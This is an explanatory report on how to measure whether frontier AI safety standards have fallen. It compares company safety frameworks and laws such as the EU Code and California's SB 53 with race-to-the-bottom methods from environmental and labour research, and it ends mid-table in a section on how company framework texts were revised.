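# Measuring whether AI safety standards have fallen over time

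## What it would mean for AI safety standards to fall

An AI safety standard is the level of precaution that a developer or government requires or practises before and after the release of an AI model. A company might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, guard the model's files against theft, or agree in advance to hold back a release if the tests go badly. Most standards for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are only a few years old. Companies wrote the early ones for themselves, and the European Union and several US states have since built rules around those documents.

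Many people say that these standards are slipping because companies are racing one another. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, a news report, describes AI companies as loosening precautions to be first, and cites a warning from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. This process is usually called a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower their standards because the others do, or might.

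### Low, fallen, or pushed down by competition

Someone who complains about AI safety standards may mean that they are low, that they have fallen, or that competition made them fall. People often treat these claims as the same, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

A single comparison with a benchmark is enough to show that standards are low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for twelve companies. It scored each company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does if it finds them. The 65 criteria came largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The benchmark was demanding, though a company that copied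 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores don't show whether standards have fallen, because the median could have risen from 10% or dropped from 30%.

Showing that standards have fallen requires measuring the same thing in the same way at least twice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks individual commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. This is evidence that standards fell, at least in the written text, even if the original commitments were excellent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also reported a decline in pledges to pause development at four leading companies in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as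 capabilities grow*.

The claim about competition is the hardest to support, because it requires evidence both that standards fell and that competition caused the fall. Useful evidence would include a company's stated reasons, the timing of its changes relative to its rivals' releases, and a comparison with developers under less commercial pressure. Anthropic's framework is unusually direct in tying a precaution to rivals' progress. Axios reported that the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, promising delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". But the wording does not establish what prompted the revision, which came during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of its models. A company may also rewrite a commitment because it has changed its view of the risk or found a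 better method. Competition can also favor higher standards. Anthropic's app, for example, rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused the military's terms.

In a race to the bottom, standards fall because of competition. The race could begin while standards are high and be well under way before anyone would call them inadequate. It also takes more than one participant. A company that cuts its testing to catch up with a rival has lowered its own standard under competitive pressure, but there is no race until other companies cut theirs in response or in anticipation. The documents already contain one practice that could lead to this. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. One company's risky release could then make another's similar release look like a small added risk, so that each release lowers the standard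 for the next.

### Paper, practice and risk

"Standards" can mean what a framework or law commits a developer to (the standard on paper) or what the developer actually does (the standard in practice). Both differ from the level of risk, which is how likely and how severe harm from the models is. Risk also depends on what the models can do and who is using them.

Suppose a company that had promised outside testing only for major releases rewrites its framework to promise it for every model. The standard on paper has risen. Pressed for time, the company then gives testers two weeks with its next model instead of the usual six, so the standard in practice has fallen. The model is a cheaper version of one already on the market and adds no new dangerous ability, so the level of risk hardly changes. A researcher could correctly report improvement by looking only at the written standard, decline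 by looking only at practice, or stability by looking only at risk.

A process indicator measures what a developer or government does for safety, such as days of testing or number of safety staff. An outcome indicator measures the result, such as incidents, harmful behaviour by models or how well safeguards hold. Process is usually easier to count, but a month of testing may be more than enough for a weak model and far too little for a strong one. Some comparisons therefore use a capability-relative measure, which sets safety effort against how capable or dangerous the models are. By this measure, a company's standards can fall even if it does as much safety work as before, because its models have become more capable or dangerous.

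### The documents that measurement draws on

Most of what outsiders know about company standards comes from documents that the companies publish. Companies published these mainly because of a promise in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (21 May 2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK government counted 16 signatories at the time, from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe, and more joined by February 2025.

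The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, ask companies not only to publish a framework but also to set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which further precautions apply, and to say at what point a severe risk would be intolerable. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below that point, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also foresaw that their approaches might change as the science developed, and promised to explain any changes publicly, with reasons. A company can therefore revise its framework without breaking the commitments, but it does break them if it leaves the revision unexplained or drops the thresholds.

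A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The main way for an outsider to check whether a developer did what it promised is to compare its framework, which contains promises about all future models, with the system card, which describes what the developer did with one of them. This check is imperfect because the same company writes both documents. It works better when the card includes findings from an external evaluator, a private or governmental body outside the developer that tests the model.

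Two sets of rules now give these documents legal weight. Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief said the Code went far beyond the Act, Euronews (2025) reported.

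The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to keep a framework that covers, among other things, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier calls for. It must also name who is responsible for what. At each periodic assessment, the company must check whether it has failed to follow its own framework. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate minimum length of testing for most cases.

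The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and incident response. The framework addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. By the time they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they may do in a system card.

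The three texts treat revision differently:

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | No fixed interval | At least every 12 months, sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework | At least once a year |
| What must accompany a change | A public update with reasons | A version number, a date and a changelog saying how and why | For a material change, the new text and a justification |
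| Recipient and deadline | The public, no deadline | The EU's AI Office, five business days | The public, 30 days |

SB 53 leaves the level of precaution to the company. A developer can legally raise the threshold at which it acts, and so act later, if it publishes the new text and justifies it. The Code is stricter on this point because it requires a framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art". But neither requires a company to list each commitment it has changed, as Zhu points out, and SB 53 does not define a "material" modification. Readers must compare the old and new versions line by line to find what was removed. Zhu uses the term "silent revision" for a material change that the company's own account does not identify.

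SB 53 also complicates measurement, because a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. A vaguer framework in 2026 could therefore reflect legal caution, with no change in what the company's engineers do. The EU rules complicate measurement in a different way, because the fullest records go to the AI Office. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

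The law is still changing, mostly towards more regulation at state level. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to check their claims. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state itself should set baseline standards. These are not yet law, but if they pass, the legal minimum in California could rise while the companies' own promises continue to weaken, and a single verdict on "AI safety standards" would hide both changes.

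### Validity, reliability and the starting year

An indicator is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Zhu's 75% is a fair measure of the direction in which companies edited their existing commitments. It is a less certain measure of how protective the frameworks became, because it counts the loss of a promise to halt development the same as the loss of one item from a list of tests. It also leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them in the denominator lowers the share of changes that weaken a framework from three quarters to just under half. Neither figure is wrong, but they measure different things, and choosing between them requires a judgement about which commitments matter. The framework scores have a similar limit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that documented commitments may not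 match actual practice.

Reliability is a matter of whether another coder, working from the same material and instructions, would get the same result. Simple percentages of agreement can flatter a study. In one of Zhu's checks, a language model re-coded 249 disputed items without seeing the earlier codes, and agreed with them 93% of the time on whether a change was material. But 93% of those items were material. Two coders who handed out that label at random, at that rate, would have agreed on about 87%. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for luck:

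α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this check it was 0.43, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Zhu found much higher agreement on a separate sample of fifty items, which two other language models coded. Alpha was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, 0.92 on whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, and about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it. The finding about direction therefore looks repeatable, but the finding about disclosure depends more on the coder. Zhu also concedes that no other human coded the material. The other coders were all Claude models, and related models may well share the same misreadings.

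The choice of starting year can decide the trend. Most data series on AI safety begin in 2023 or later. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and before that there was no comparable document to weaken. A series that starts in 2022 therefore shows standards appearing from nothing, while one that starts with the first versions shows most later edits loosening them. Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, rose at first and then fell, as Zhu notes, so a series that begins at the peak shows only the decline. Early versions may also make a poor baseline because companies wrote them before they had much experience of applying them, and some of the promises may have been impractical from the start. With so few years of data, a researcher can either report the trend from several starting points or choose the start by an outside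 event, such as the Seoul summit, before looking at the numbers.

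## How environmental and labour researchers measured falling standards

The fear that governments will undercut one another's standards in a "race to the bottom" is much older than AI. The French statesman Jacques Necker set out the basic argument in 1788, according to *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022). Labour researchers did not test it rigorously until the mid-2000s, when they first had yearly data on how well many countries respected workers' rights in practice. Environmental researchers had started a few years earlier. Both groups had far more data than AI researchers have now, and they still disagree about whether the race exists. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured standards.

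### Why stringency is hard to measure

Economists use the word stringency for how demanding a rule is for those it binds. In *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, Brunel and Levinson (2016) argued that the main difficulty in measuring stringency is conceptual, so collecting more data would not be enough. They named four obstacles: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and the age of capital.

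Multidimensionality means that governments regulate many things in many ways. A country might tax diesel heavily but set loose limits on sulphur from power stations, and there is no natural unit for adding the two together. Some researchers have used a single rule to represent all the others. *Measuring environmental policy stringency* (Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini, 2020) mentions the lead content of petrol as one example. But a government could ban leaded petrol and still leave its rivers unprotected.

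Simultaneity arises when a policy and the conditions around it affect each other. A city with dangerous smog has more reason to adopt strict limits than a city with clean air. Someone comparing the two may find stricter rules where the air is dirtier and wrongly conclude that the rules do nothing.

A country's mix of industries affects measures of its environmental standards. Under the same rules, a country full of steel mills will emit more, and spend more on pollution control, than a country full of banks. If the mills close, both figures fall even though the rules haven't changed. Average scores for AI companies can likewise shift when the list of companies changes.

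The age of capital matters because many rules apply only to new plants. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires costly sulphur controls on new boilers but not on existing ones. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year. A state with strict rules for new boilers may therefore keep its old, dirty ones for longer, and a researcher who judged the state by its emissions would consider it lax.

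### Spending, laws, enforcement and pollution

For many years the most common measure was compliance spending, the amount firms report paying to control pollution. Rules that otherwise have no common unit can then be compared in money. But the figures come from company surveys, which have poor coverage across countries, and they depend on the price of compliance as well as the rules. If a cheaper filter comes on the market, firms can meet the same limit for less, and measured stringency falls.

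Other researchers score the laws themselves. The best-developed example is the Environmental Policy Stringency index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its database covers fifteen policy instruments, including price-based ones, such as taxes on carbon dioxide and guaranteed payments for solar power, and limits on pollutants such as sulphur and particles. *How stringent are environmental policies?* (OECD, 2016) describes the index as a composite of selected instruments, mainly related to climate. A country could therefore tighten its rules on drinking water without changing its score. Anyone building an index of AI rules would also have to choose which rules to include.

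The OECD working paper behind the index, *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, acknowledges that the index simplifies a complex reality. It also reports fairly high correlations between the index and other measures, including surveys of how strict people think the rules are and measures based on environmental outcomes. Galeotti and colleagues made a broader comparison of thirteen indicators for 19 OECD countries from 1995 to 2009. The law-based indices and the emissions-based measures agreed with each other fairly well, but measures of effort, such as firms' spending and government research budgets, gave significantly different results. The four effort measures also disagreed with each other and showed similar trends only for France, so a researcher could have reported a rise or a fall for the same country depending on which one they chose.

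Enforcement counts, such as the number of inspections or fines, can reveal a loosening that doesn't show in the text of the law. Du and Li (2024), in *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute?*, studied Chinese cities during the trade war with the United States. A 1% increase in the US tariff raised sulphur dioxide by 0.9% and fine particles by 0.7%. The extra pollution came mostly at night, and the cities more exposed to tariffs fined fewer firms for breaking environmental rules. This is evidence that enforcement can weaken quietly, but not that cities were responding to one another's leniency, because the pressure came from the threat of an economic downturn.

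A rise in the number of fines is also ambiguous, because officials may have become stricter or firms may have broken more rules. Complaints may likewise increase while workers' treatment improves, if workers become more confident of their rights and report more violations.

Pollution is an outcome indicator, so researchers can use it without having to interpret laws or fines. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, a World Bank paper, Wheeler (2001) used air quality to test the prediction that environmental standards collapse as polluters threaten to move to poorer countries. The paper covered the United States and Brazil, China and Mexico, which were then the three largest recipients of foreign investment in the developing world. Wheeler concluded that the trends clearly contradicted the prediction. This is strong evidence that air quality did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the rules were not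 loosened, because air can become cleaner for other reasons, such as newer machinery or a shift away from heavy industry.

Brunel and Levinson tried to remove the effect of a country's mix of industries. An earlier version of their work, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, proposed a measure built from emissions data. As Galeotti and colleagues explain it, the measure compares the emissions one would predict from a country's industries, using worldwide averages for each industry, with its actual emissions:

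stringency = predicted emissions per unit of output ÷ actual emissions per unit of output

Suppose steelmaking emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant per million dollars of output worldwide, and banking emits 1 tonne. For a country that earns half its income from each, the predicted figure is 5.5 tonnes per million dollars. If it actually emits 4.4, its score is 5.5 divided by 4.4, or 1.25, which suggests stricter rules than average. If its steel mills close, the predicted and actual figures both fall, so the closure alone does not change the score much. The score also depends on things other than policy, including fuel prices and the age of the country's factories.

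### Testing whether governments respond to one another

Even a perfect measure of stringency could show only that standards fell. Many countries might loosen their rules in the same decade because of a recession, without any of them paying attention to the others. To find out whether they respond to one another, which economists call strategic interaction, researchers regress one jurisdiction's standard on its competitors' standards:

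Sᵢₜ = aᵢ + ρ Σⱼ wᵢⱼₜ Sⱼₜ + b Xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Sᵢₜ is the standard in jurisdiction i in year t, and the sum is a weighted average of the standards in all the other jurisdictions. The weight wᵢⱼₜ represents how closely i watches competitor j. The constant aᵢ represents lasting characteristics particular to i, Xᵢₜ represents other influences such as income and politics, and eᵢₜ is the unexplained part. The main interest is in ρ, which is zero if jurisdictions ignore their competitors and 0.5 if a jurisdiction lowers its standard by half a point when its competitors' average falls by one point.

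Fredriksson, List and Millimet (2003) observe in *Chasing the Smokestack* that researchers normally read any nonzero value of ρ as a sign of strategic interaction. In an earlier version, Fredriksson and List (2002) point out that this may be too narrow, because governments can compete with several policies at once. A state might answer a rival's looser pollution rules with a tax cut, and a regression on pollution rules alone would miss the response.

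Simultaneity is a more serious problem here because if Argentina responds to Brazil, Brazil probably responds to Argentina, and a simple correlation mixes the two responses together. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that changes Brazil's standards but has no direct effect on Argentina's. Researchers often use politics in the competing country. For example, a new government in Brazil may change Brazilian labour policy, and if Argentine policy then changes too, Brazil's change was probably the cause. The method fails if the same political mood brought new governments to power in both countries.

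Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied this design to 135 countries over 17 years. They found that cuts in labour standards in other countries lower a country's own standards, and that the effect is strongest among developing countries with weak standards. Their working paper, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), gives fuller results for 148 countries from 1985 to 2002.

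They used the political scientist Layna Mosley's index of collective labour rights, such as the rights to form unions, bargain and strike. It covers 37 types of violation, of which 21 concern whether the law protects a right and the rest concern recorded violations in practice. It leaves out minimum wages and working conditions. The correlation between a country's scores for laws and practices was only 0.20, so reading the laws alone would have revealed little about how unions were treated in practice.

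The main version of the regression gave larger economies more weight, on the reasoning that they attract more investment and so matter more as competitors. The estimate of ρ was 0.41. The researchers also tried weighting countries by income per person and by openness to trade. The table shows how far a country's own score fell when its competitors' weighted average fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation:

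| Competitors weighted by | Combined index | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | 3.8% | 3.0% | No significant effect |
| Income per person | 6.1% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Openness to trade | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

With every set of weights, practices responded more than laws. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments keep worker-friendly laws for the sake of appearances and compete by ignoring violations. They also found that countries that had ratified the main international conventions on union rights tended to have better laws but worse practices, which fits this explanation. However, some governments may have been unable to enforce their laws, which would look the same in the data.

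An estimate of 0.41 implies that competition makes an existing decline in standards worse, but not that standards keep falling until none are left. Something else may have to start the decline. Suppose an outside event leads every country to cut its standard by one point. Each country then cuts another 0.41 points in response to the others, then 0.41 of that amount, and so on, until the responses die out at a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.41), or about 1.7 points. The regression also includes the previous year's standard, so some of the adjustment carries over and the final fall would be larger.

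The estimates also depend heavily on how the regression treats time. Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady trend. When they instead gave each year its own constant, which absorbs anything that affected all countries that year, the estimate for the combined index went from 0.41 to −5.8. They argue that the negative estimate is an artefact, because a country's own score is left out of its competitors' average, so high-scoring countries automatically face a slightly lower average than low-scoring ones. This explanation is reasonable, but their main result still lacks the usual control for worldwide shocks. They defend it by noting that laws and practices declined along similar paths, so a shared trend would have produced similar estimates for both, but the estimates differed.

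A few large countries can also dominate the results. In Asia the estimate was negative, as if countries raised their standards when their neighbours lowered theirs. When the researchers removed China and India from the sample, they found no significant effect.

### Separating a race to the bottom from a race to the top

A positive ρ is equally consistent with a race to the top and a race to the bottom, because the regression estimates a single slope from both rises and falls. With a slope of 0.41, a country's score moves 4.1 points in the same direction as its competitors' scores when theirs move by ten. The slope would be positive even if governments only copied one another's improvements. They might do this because workers see better conditions abroad and demand the same at home, which economists call yardstick competition.

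Davies and Vadlamannati recognised the problem. Because both laws and practices had worsened over the period, they concluded that the race was to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi consider that conclusion premature, because standards could have fallen for domestic reasons in most countries, while the link between countries could have come mainly from cases in which they improved together.

An asymmetric test deals with this by allowing a different slope for each situation. Much of this work concerns US states, which have some freedom over how strictly they enforce federal environmental laws. In 2002, Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet helped start it by testing whether states adjust their environmental policies to those of other states. Later researchers separated states that were stricter than their competitors from states that were laxer. In a race to the bottom, a strict state should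 loosen its enforcement to match its competitors, while a lax state has no reason to change. If lax states catch up with strict ones, the race is to the top.

Findings have differed between datasets. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors', as a race to the bottom predicts. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied the enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to one another, but not only when their own enforcement was stricter. In a doctoral thesis of the same year, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, Konisky reported that competition led some states to weaken their efforts and others to strengthen them, differences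 that an average across all states can hide.

Konisky and Woods later returned to the subject together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, using 35 years of data on surface mining and air pollution. This time they found strong evidence of the asymmetric pattern, and for mining the effect was larger under Republican presidents. The new study also covers a different set of programmes, so the longer series alone may not explain why the results differ. Still, a researcher with only Konisky's sixteen years of data would have had good reason to reject a conclusion that the later evidence supports.

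Another way to establish the direction of change is to study a type of event that can lower standards but not raise them. Many US states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that competition between states helped these laws spread. Because the laws cap strictness, their spread cannot be a race to the top. But a cap affects only states that would otherwise have gone beyond the federal minimum, and the spread of these laws does not measure how much protection anyone lost.

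For labour standards, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi applied a directional test to competition between exporters, keeping only the cases in which competitors' practices had, on the whole, worsened since the previous year. They treated countries that exported similar products as close competitors and gave more weight to large exporters, since Cambodian garment makers are likely to watch China more closely than Chinese ones watch Cambodia. Unlike many earlier studies, they did not assume that every country faces the same total amount of competition.

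They found no race to the bottom in either of their two samples, which covered 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. The estimated slope in the first sample was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slope in the second was slightly negative and also not significant. They also looked for regulatory chill, in which competition keeps standards from rising without making them fall. If chill were at work, countries should improve their practices once their competitors had improved. They found no sign of this.

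Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no significant effect when they put the improving cases back in, so the test of direction does not by itself explain why their results differ from those of Davies and Vadlamannati. They also studied competition for export markets, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, and governments might respond only to the latter. The later study therefore weakens the evidence for a race to the bottom in labour standards but does not rule one out.

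### Whether lower standards attract business

Governments have the most reason to join a race to the bottom if lower standards bring in investment. Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, tested whether they do and whether countries respond to each other's standards. As Kamata (2020) describes the design in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, Olney compared employment protection in 26 OECD countries with the sales of US companies' affiliates there. Protection was measured with an OECD index that reflects such things as notice periods and compensation for dismissed workers. Looser protection brought more US investment, with a larger effect on the more mobile types. The strictness of a country's rules also moved with that of its neighbours, which Olney interpreted as countries undercutting one another. However, the same correlation would appear if neighbours had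 tightened their rules together.

Kamata ran a similar test of the first link on 51 countries between 1985 and 2015. A 1% reduction in the employment protection index went with a 1.2% larger stock of foreign investment the following year. But the effect appeared mainly in the 24 countries that joined the OECD before 1985, and may not apply to the other 27. Looser protection therefore seems to attract investment most clearly in rich countries, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati found the strongest competition among developing countries with weak standards.

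These findings can both be right, because a race requires only that politicians believe lower standards attract investment. It is therefore useful to ask the people who make the decisions. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* surveyed state environmental managers in the US and found that they were sensitive to the effects of their decisions on industry. A survey can show motives that enforcement statistics cannot, though officials may not admit to relaxing the rules, or may overstate the pressure they are under.

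### Applying these methods to AI

In the labour studies, competition affected practices more than it affected laws, so a study of AI standards that looked only at laws and company frameworks could miss most of a decline. To measure enforcement of a law such as California's SB 53, researchers might count the violations officials pursued and the penalties they collected. For a company's own framework, they might measure the share of promised tests the company carried out before each release. Penalty counts would be as ambiguous as counts of environmental fines, because more penalties could mean stricter officials or worse conduct. The share of tests completed is easier to interpret, but it rises if a company promises fewer tests, so researchers would also need to report the number promised.

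The sample should also stay the same throughout. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi included only countries with data for every year, so that no country could change the average by joining or leaving the sample. A study of AI could likewise follow a fixed group of companies and report newcomers separately. However, the fixed group would leave out those newcomers, who may be under the most pressure to cut corners.

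To test for direction, researchers would need to compare what companies do after a rival weakens a commitment with what they do after a rival strengthens one. A simple correlation between companies would be especially misleading here, because the cluster of first frameworks that followed the Seoul summit would look like companies responding strongly to one another.

There may be too few AI companies for such a test to work. Davies and Vadlamannati's published study had about 2,300 country-year observations, while Zhu had twelve framework revisions. Directional tests also exclude much of the data. When Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi kept only the cases in which competitors' practices had worsened, their panel of 137 countries over 18 years shrank to 884 observations. The same selection among AI companies might leave only a handful. With so few, one company could determine the result, as China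 and India did in the Asian sample.

Timing is also a problem. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi compared each country's practices with those of its competitors a year earlier, but warn that governments may also respond to changes they expect competitors to make. AI companies can respond to a rival's release within weeks, or act before it happens, so yearly data would often not show which company moved first. Dated records of individual decisions are likely to be more useful.

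Environmental and labour researchers had to estimate from statistics how governments respond to their competitors, or survey officials about it. AI researchers have better evidence in this respect, because some AI companies have written into their frameworks how they will respond to competitors, as Anthropic did with its conditional promise to delay. Only a company's later conduct can show whether it acts on such a clause.

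AI technology also changes much faster. A limit on sulphur dioxide meant roughly the same thing in 2010 as in 1990, because a tonne of the gas did about as much harm, but how much two weeks of testing achieves depends on the model being tested. One way to adjust for this, based on Brunel and Levinson's ratio, is to compare a company's precautions with the average for models of similar capability at the time. But if every company halved its testing in the same year, the average would halve too, so each company's score would stay the same and the measure would miss the decline.

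## Changes in the text of company safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks are AI's closest equivalent to the labour laws that earlier researchers coded, and several companies have revised theirs more than once. To measure how much a framework changed, and in which direction, a researcher has to apply the same rules to every sentence of every version, because finding one weakened sentence doesn't show the overall change. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, did this in September 2026 for all the companies that had revised their frameworks.

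### Turning documents into data

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Zhu looked for every public version of these frameworks and collected 43 files, plus nine companion documents. The collection also includes the company's own account of what changed in each revision, either a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy with every insertion and deletion marked).

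Nine of the 43 files exist because a company changed a framework's text without changing its version number. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of version 1.1 of its framework, which no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable existing models.

Five of the twelve companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have issued only one version. The other seven made nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them. Most of the untraced revisions are ones for which Anthropic published a redline. Leaving these out makes sense in a study of disclosure, because a redline shows the reader every change, but it makes less sense in a count of whether commitments became stronger or weaker. As a check, Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found 56 commitments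 unchanged, four weaker and one new.

The unit of analysis is the commitment, a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording that ranges from "must" to "may". The plain present tense ("we test every model before release") counts as the strongest form because in a policy document it describes a standing practice. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count as commitments.

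For each pair of versions, the coder takes every commitment in the earlier text and looks for the passage in the later text that deals with the same subject, even if the company has moved or renumbered it. The coder then searches the later text for commitments with no predecessor. Each commitment gets one of six codes:

- retained
- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- relocated, if it survives only in a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations
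- added

A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened. The twelve pairs produced 710 coded entries.

A change is material, and so is included in the results, if it alters at least one of six dimensions of a commitment: its scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a result. For example, xAI changed who carries out the work when it dropped a promise that outsiders would test its safeguards, and replacing "will" with "may" makes a promise less binding. Rewording at the same strength is not material. Under a rule based on legal drafting, the coder treats items after "including" as defining what a commitment covers and items after "for example" as only illustrating it.

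These rules still leave room for judgement. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and version 3.0 to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu classed this as a weakening because the number had gone. That reason is disputable because the number followed "e.g.", and changes to illustrative examples are immaterial under the codebook. But version 3.0 also narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research to one that "has been used" for it. On a plain reading, DeepMind could now wait until the acceleration had happened, so the classification holds, though the coding notes give the missing number as the reason.

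### How much change companies disclosed

To measure silent revision, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. A change counts as announced if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog records that its rule for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." A change counts as partly announced if the reader would learn only what kind of commitment had changed. Microsoft's changelog has an entry about "adjusting" how often the company reviews its framework, but the entry omits that the interval doubled from six months to twelve. A change counts as silent if the account does not point to it. OpenAI promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and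 none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers the difference.

The silent revision rate has a strict form, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the 118 unannounced changes, is 30%. The strict rate ranged from 48% for DeepMind's version 3.1 to 86% for Microsoft's 2026 revision.

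The other four revisions are all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves their 88 material changes out of both rates. That is defensible, because there was no account to check for omissions, but it means the company that disclosed least does not affect the result. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rates also depend on how changes are grouped for counting. If a company loosens five related commitments and describes the changes in one general sentence, all five can count as undisclosed under the strict rate. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

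Longer accounts were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but a reader could identify only 28 of the 86 material changes from it. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) offered to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes" rather than to list them. The account did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Yet the earlier version 2.0 included a pledge to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that revision.

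Listing separate items seems to help. The more items a company listed, the lower its strict rate tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.58), though eight revisions are too few to establish this. A redline helps most. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts published alongside it identified only three. Obsolete updated its 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* after publication to clarify that a redline showed changes to one of the company's early promises, though Anthropic's version-history page did not explicitly highlight them.

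### Which way the text moved

The table gives the counts for each revision. The first share is the proportion of material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The second also includes additions in the total.

| New version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Weakening share, existing commitments | Weakening share, with additions |
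|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (Oct 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 59% |
| Anthropic 3.0 (Feb 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 65% |
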